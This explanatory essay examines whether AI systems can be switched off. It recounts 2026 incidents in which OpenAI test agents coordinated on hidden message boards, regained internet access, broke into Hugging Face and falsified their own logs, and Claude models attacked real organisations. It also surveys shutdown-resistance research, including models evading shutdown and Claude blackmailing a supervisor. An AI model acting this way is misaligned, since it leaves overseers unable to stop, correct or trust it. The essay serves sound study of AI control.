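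The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

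Nobody knows how much damage the electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would do to computers indoors. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. Power grids are more exposed, and people would need them to survive and to keep fighting the AI system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

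Shutting down the internet could be a way to stop the AI system from spreading and its copies from coordinating, but the internet has few central points. The companies that run its main networks could withdraw the routing information that directs traffic between them, but many of those companies are outside the United States. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. Even without those servers, most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored records, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

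People could also disconnect the physical network. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. None of these shutdowns would remove the AI system from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI against AI. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are still highly speculative. A tool that could defeat a rogue AI might need the same independence that made the rogue dangerous, and restrictions that kept the tool under control might cause it to lose. One advantage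 is that the tool's operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an early rehearsal, a RAND exercise run four times, in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

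Vermeer's study is a preliminary look at a few options in the worst case. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone could stop a highly capable system after it had spread worldwide, but it does not estimate how likely that spread is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. The failures of 2026 are better evidence about the earlier steps, and they happened in conditions that should have made stopping easy.

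### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that Hugging Face found in its systems belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI ran the tests in isolated environments and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for each other in a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass their test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

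The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unapproved message for other agents | 0 |
| About 26 May | OpenAI staff see an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 14 |
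| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise against stopping the test | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline and revokes credentials | 54 |
| 8 July | Agents have a new message board and internet access | 57 |
| 10 July | Agents find and share Hugging Face users' credentials | 59 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 65 |
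| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 68 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 70 |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | 78 |

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem within two weeks, but the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By then at least two groups at the company had come across the board: the staff who saw it in late May and the responders who investigated the 27 June alert.

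Those June responders also traced the activity to a particular hacking test, but they made the wrong decision about it. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, 22 days before the alert that finally ended it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

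OpenAI's response on 5 July did not prevent the activity from resuming. The shared service had stopped working the night before because the agents had used it so heavily. OpenAI took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. After the company restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, agents created another board and regained internet access within about a day.

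OpenAI had repaired the service but kept using the same model. Some of the agents ran on a model that had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Repairing the service could not remove behaviour the model had learned, so in Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI had contained the incident without neutralising its cause.

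Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July, which concerned activity inside OpenAI, came nine days after the agents found the credentials and six days after the break-in ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained.

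Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had known about the attack for several days without being able to switch off the model, while OpenAI, which could have switched it off, was unaware of the attack.

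OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, soon after it understood what was happening, and blocked them from running at all the next day. Confirming that everything was off took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found another version still in use. The agents had also left material in OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access.

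The decisive alert came 68 days after the first message, but counting from that message probably makes OpenAI look slower than it was, since the message only asked other agents for a missing file. The alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July. Both periods are far longer than the time OpenAI needed to start halting the tests, so a faster off switch would have made little difference.

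Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part.

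The arithmetic about scattered copies does not apply to these 700 agents, because they were all part of tests that one company could end. The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert. METR could not establish why so many runs ended together.

METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read those records. About 7% of the records investigators checked contained successful, small-scale falsifications. A system's own logs may therefore be unreliable evidence that it has shut down.

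The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so the evidence for what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes mostly from the company's own account, though that account is unflattering to the company. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the agents' actions in the incident, so the incident is better evidence about tests inside AI companies than about the products they sell.

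### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. No one noticed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had detected anything. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR.

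Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, so here too almost all of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, whose security system automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed it, and Anthropic did not learn of the upload until its July review. In another incident, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the record of that incident.

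Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made public on 4 August. During the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure to isolate it.

Volunteers may have even less power to stop agents than a company like Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective uncovered the extent of the activity. The wiki's moderators had started deleting the agents' pages in June but could not stop the agents. One agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page.

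## Why a capable system might avoid being switched off

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained internet access after staff had cut it off, apparently to pass their tests. Nobody has shown that they were trying to survive. The standard argument is that an AI system can be expected to avoid shutdown even if it has no wish to survive, as long as it has a goal and can work out what would get in the way of that goal.

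The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system could have reason to avoid being switched off. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot will play no chess once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to almost any other task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general version, known as instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some subgoals, such as staying on and gathering resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

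Critics mostly accept that staying on would help with most goals, but they question whether a system would therefore try to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system might likewise have several goals, and obeying its operators might matter more to it than finishing its work. The chess argument is therefore incomplete without an account of the system's other goals.

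### Counting possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state an agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They modeled shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

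Suppose an agent can stay permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to those states. Shutdown gets the 4 in only six, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. If there were 1,000 alternatives to shutdown, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

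The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay produces a function that makes staying on better. So among the functions produced by such swaps, at least as many make staying on optimal as make shutdown optimal, and the imbalance grows with the number of other states the agent could end up in. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

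The theorem is about power because Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state *s*, and *γ* is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. Shutdown scores low on this measure because it leaves the agent no further choices.

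The result covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and the part about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely learn optimal policies, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over anyway. They also conjecture, without proof, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

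A larger difficulty is that "most" in the theorem means most ways of shuffling rewards among states, whereas developers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues recognise. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most ways of shuffling the values produce a criminal, but the person is no more dangerous than before.

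Thorstad's other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could solve the problem by offering every AI system a Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is probably because an intelligent agent would treat all those states as much the same. But then we can learn little from counting states about whether it would avoid shutdown.

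Thorstad discusses a further doubt, raised by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow's model also suggests that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the theorem from optimal agents to trained ones. It assumes that training fixes an agent's rewards only in the situations the agent met during training, and that every reward function consistent with those situations is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the same swapping argument shows that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that modern systems apply what they learned in training to new cases. For example, a model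 that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never met one.

These objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts of what real systems will do. They weaken the chess argument less, because people usually give an AI agent a particular task, and we can see without counting possible goals that shutdown would interrupt that task.

### The Off-Switch Game

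*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, the robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that the human knows which.

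| Robot's choice | Value if the action is good | Value if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Deferring to a perfectly rational human has an expected value 4 higher than acting, because the human prevents a 20% chance of losing 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot useful information, and in this model the robot loses nothing by getting it.

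Once the human makes mistakes, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, which exceeds the value of acting, 4, only when *e* is below one third. At *e* = 0.5, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 2. The human can still switch the robot off, but doing so gives the robot no information about whether the action was a good idea.

The kind of mistake also matters, and in this example an overcautious human is more of a problem than a careless one. If the human stops good actions with probability *a* and allows bad ones with probability *b*, deferring is worth 8 − 8*a* − 4*b*. If the human misses every bad action but never stops a good one, deferring is no worse for the robot than acting at once. But if the human stops more than half of the good actions, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch even when the human catches every bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis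 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot's willingness to let people stop it can therefore depend on how reliable they seem and how sure the robot is that its action is good. If the robot raises its estimate of that probability from 0.8 to 0.99, deferring is worthwhile only when the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If the robot is certain, acting is better than deferring whenever there is any chance that the human will stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

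That is reassuring when the person who might switch the robot off is a toddler, but less so when adults are supervising a system that knows more than they do. The robot decides whether to defer using its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it is mistakenly 99% sure that a harmful action is good, it will be very unwilling to defer, even though this is when people most need to be able to stop it.

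Designers could make the robot less certain about what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. With other sources available, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

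*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its version of the game, more information can make the robot defer either more or less, so explaining the situation to the human does not reliably make the robot defer.

The most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. If a system has some other goal, a person's decision to stop it gives it no evidence about how to achieve that goal, so the system has no reason in the game to leave the switch enabled.

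### Corrigibility and simple fixes

Researchers would prefer a system that accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, even when it calculates that continuing would be better. They call this disposition corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for it in a 2015 paper, which Thorstad summarises. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

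Rewarding the system for shutting down is an obvious fix, but its effect depends on the size of the reward. If the system expects 100 points from carrying on and 90 from shutting down, it still has a reason to avoid shutdown. Raising the shutdown reward to 110 gives it a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening or tricking someone into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues raised this danger of manipulation. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) think the danger is less serious than it looks and that building systems that aim to be shut down is a promising approach to safety.

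A more careful fix, called utility indifference, sets the reward for shutdown equal to whatever the system would have expected from carrying on, which is 100 points in this case. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains why a simple version of this is fragile. The system may still have a reason to avoid ever reaching the point where someone could press the button. It lets people shut it down if avoiding that point would lose it any reward, but not if it would gain even slightly, for instance by using the button's parts or computing power for something else.

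The simple version of utility indifference also gives the system no reason to build off switches into other systems it creates. If its options really are exactly equal, its goals don't determine what it will do, so people could not rely on it to leave its own off switch working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares and colleagues could obtain was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

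### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) narrows the problem to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper show why it is hard to design an agent that does all three.

Suppose an agent values the outcome at 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and at 2 if someone does. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected value is then 6 for leaving the button alone, 9.2 for trying to prevent a press, and 2.8 for trying to cause one. If the two values were swapped, trying to cause a press would be best. With these probabilities, leaving the button alone is never the best choice unless the agent values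 both outcomes equally.

Thornley's first theorem generalises this. As Thorstad sets it out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in some fairly standard ways, that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it judges tampering only by its results. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will reliably try to influence the button. The other theorems concern how often an agent will have such a preference and how much it will give up to act on it. A patient agent is a bigger problem because it will give up more now for the sake of what it can do later.

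Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise generally prefer to carry on and still prefer to stop when someone asks. The request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the Off-Switch Game, and an agent that values people's wishes would care about defying them. Thornley would have to assume that such an agent was badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, to show that it would resist shutdown even as it headed for catastrophe.

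That seems a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe. It is less reassuring to an engineer, because people most need a working off switch when an agent is confused or indifferent.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a ten-minute run of good work to a ten-minute run of bad work. But it would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run, so it would have no reason to spend resources on changing when it stops.

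Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two identical jobs will take whichever pays a dollar more, but an extra dollar probably won't settle the matter for someone who cannot choose between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer. Similarly, a small gain from tampering should not sway an agent that has no preference between long and short runs, though it would sway one that was indifferent.

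To train for this, researchers use a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length it has already chosen. The agent does best by varying the length at random while working as well as it can within each run. They then score it on two measures. "Neutrality" is

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always picks the longer one scores 0. "Usefulness" compares how much the agent achieves with the most it could have achieved in a run of that length.

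In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues tested the method on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to be both neutral and useful. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method and also tested it on four language models. They gave the models a kind of situation that was not in their training, in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. They report that the method lowered the share of answers in which models did this by 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with the same models trained on a conventional reward. When influencing shutdown offered little benefit, the drop was 17 to 27 points.

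This is encouraging because the effect carried over to unfamiliar situations in all four models. But the models were answering questions about hypothetical choices, and a reduction of this size is far from a guarantee.

Thorstad also argues that the method reduces performance too much. In one example, an agent on a grid can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins. A conventionally trained agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would still do so if the longer run offered a hundred times as many coins. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Performance would suffer most in work where the agent decides how long to continue,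 such as a long research project it could abandon early.

### The Palisade experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tested whether existing models resist shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down, and counted it as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad describes the study as the most comprehensive of its kind.

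Those rates come from the version in which the models had no instruction to allow shutdown. Adding one cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

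Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The resistance disappeared once they stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first.

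Thorstad reports two further results from the same team. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next task. The models also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, although that information should have made a system trying to preserve itself resist more.

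The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks. In the online discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one commenter thought the results fitted a model that recognises the value of staying on but gives more weight to explicit instructions. A reply distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, where a system avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from general instrumental convergence, where a system avoids shutdown because staying on would help with whatever goals it has. The Palisade results are decent evidence of the narrow kind but very little of the general kind.

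A system that resists being switched off only for the sake of its task may be bad enough for the people trying to stop it. The chess robot in Omohundro's argument has no interest in survival apart from chess. The DeepMind results do suggest that the problem in these models was shallow, since clearer wording removed it. But clearer wording would be a weak safeguard in an emergency, when people may not have time to find it.

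Another experiment from 2025 is harder to explain as confusion about instructions. Thorstad describes how Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which the model could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can behave this way, but a fictional scenario is a poor guide to how often it would happen in real use.

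### Newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted a request to stop into records of software tasks in progress and observed what the model did next. They used six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests across all the models. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

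Most models nearly always stopped. The overall failure rates for the three collections of tasks were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, had the highest rate, 11.7%.

The signature check mattered a great deal. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without it. In other tests, they hid a fake request to stop inside a file or search result that the model would read while working, and the model was supposed to keep going. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, one of the three collections.

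| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When models had no way to verify requests to stop, those that readily obeyed real requests also tended to obey fake ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes but failed to stop for 23% of the real requests. The Off-Switch Game gives a reason to expect this trade-off. If a request might come from anyone, it is weaker evidence of what the operator wants, so a system has less reason to obey it. The experiment doesn't show that the models reason this way, but it suggests that verifiable commands would make systems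 easier to stop.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason models gave for continuing after a request to stop was doubt about who sent it. Most of those cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the check for whether the request was genuine. Other responses said the task took priority or was nearly finished. After a warning that it had used most of its computing budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On tasks taken from real developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed the request. A separate AI model sorted these explanations, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

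Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model does after it receives a request to stop, so a system that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals that people gave the models in the task, so they can't show how a model would behave if it had picked up some other goal in training. Stopping on request also doesn't prevent harm that nobody has noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the lowest failure rates in these tests, but it was also one of the models behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

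## Why people might not stop a system they could stop

An AI system that always stops when asked will keep running if nobody asks. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against halting the tests whose agents later broke into Hugging Face. The staff misjudged the danger, but people who understand a danger can also decide that they would lose too much by stopping.

### When stopping is worth the cost

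A simple rule is to stop a system when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that it will do serious harm if it keeps running, *H* is the size of the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. The break-even probability is therefore *C*/*H*. If the harm would be $100 billion, a shutdown that costs $1 billion is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 1%. A shutdown that costs $20 billion is worthwhile only above 20%.

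As people come to depend on a system, shutting it down costs more, so they may need stronger evidence of danger before they act, even if the system is no safer. If there is a 5% chance of a $100 billion loss, the expected loss from carrying on is $5 billion. That would justify a shutdown that costs $1 billion when few people depend on the system, but not one that costs $20 billion once many do.

Dependence doesn't always raise the break-even risk, because a widely used system may also be able to do more harm. If the loss from switching the system off and the harm it could do both grow twentyfold, the break-even risk stays at 1%. It rises when the loss grows faster than the harm. This could easily happen with a model that is good at hacking, since a few malicious users might be enough to cause a disaster, while every new customer adds to the loss from switching it off.

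The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than that to avoid an irreversible catastrophe, so they should be willing to stop the system at a lower risk than the rule suggests. A short pause costs less than an indefinite shutdown, so it may be worthwhile even when a shutdown is not, if it gives investigators time to learn something.

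### Dependence, incentives and false alarms

Cutting off a system's computing power stops its legitimate uses along with the dangerous one. In the AFP interview that RTL Today published, the computer security researcher Papernot said this will make computing power harder to use as a kill switch as institutions automate more of their work. He called the costs "enormous". Businesses, public offices and hospitals that had nothing to do with the problem would bear much of them.

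Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that people's growing dependence on AI is a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own. He thinks talk of kill switches can mislead people into thinking such a will is the greatest danger. But dependence would also make people slower to stop a system that did act against them.

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who studied ways to stop a rogue AI, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. A company that shuts down its system disrupts its own operations and may fall behind competitors. It may also bear only part of the harm from keeping the system running, which raises the risk it will tolerate. The table gives the break-even probabilities for a harm of $100 billion, assuming the company pays the whole cost of stopping.

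| Cost of stopping | Company bears all the harm | Company bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 5% | 50% |
| $20 billion | 20% | Never worthwhile |

In the bottom right case, stopping would cost the company $20 billion and save it only $10 billion, so it would carry on even if disaster were certain. In practice, customers share the cost of a shutdown, and fines or lawsuits can increase the company's share of the harm. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their share of the harm from a very large catastrophe must be small.

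Competition can also mean that a company does little good by stopping its system, even if the threat is serious. If rivals sell models that are just as dangerous, malicious users can switch to one of those. Each company may then have a reason to continue, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

False alarms are another reason to hesitate. Suppose one run of a system in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of those runs but also raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it would raise 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so each alarm has only about an 8% chance of being real. If a real failure would cause $100 billion in losses, an 8% chance of one is enough to justify a $1 billion shutdown but not a $20 billion one. Staff could investigate each alarm first, but a real failure would continue while they investigated. With about eleven false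 alarms for every real one, they might also start to investigate less carefully.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

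Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

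According to the Miami Herald, the White House called Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to disable the models. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from using the models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The department warned of criminal and civil penalties.

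Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It announced the suspension at about 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), which copied the notice from Anthropic's status page. Some customers used the models through Amazon's cloud service, so Amazon had to act too. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces a 9:26 p.m. notice in which Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

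Restoring the models took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes them as a group of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

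Anthropic obeyed the legal order, but it had resisted stopping voluntarily. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration first asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had a lot to lose, since it had recently filed to sell shares to the public and investors had valued it at $965 billion. That fits Vermeer's point about incentives, but the company also had a more respectable reason to refuse, because it thought the danger was very small.

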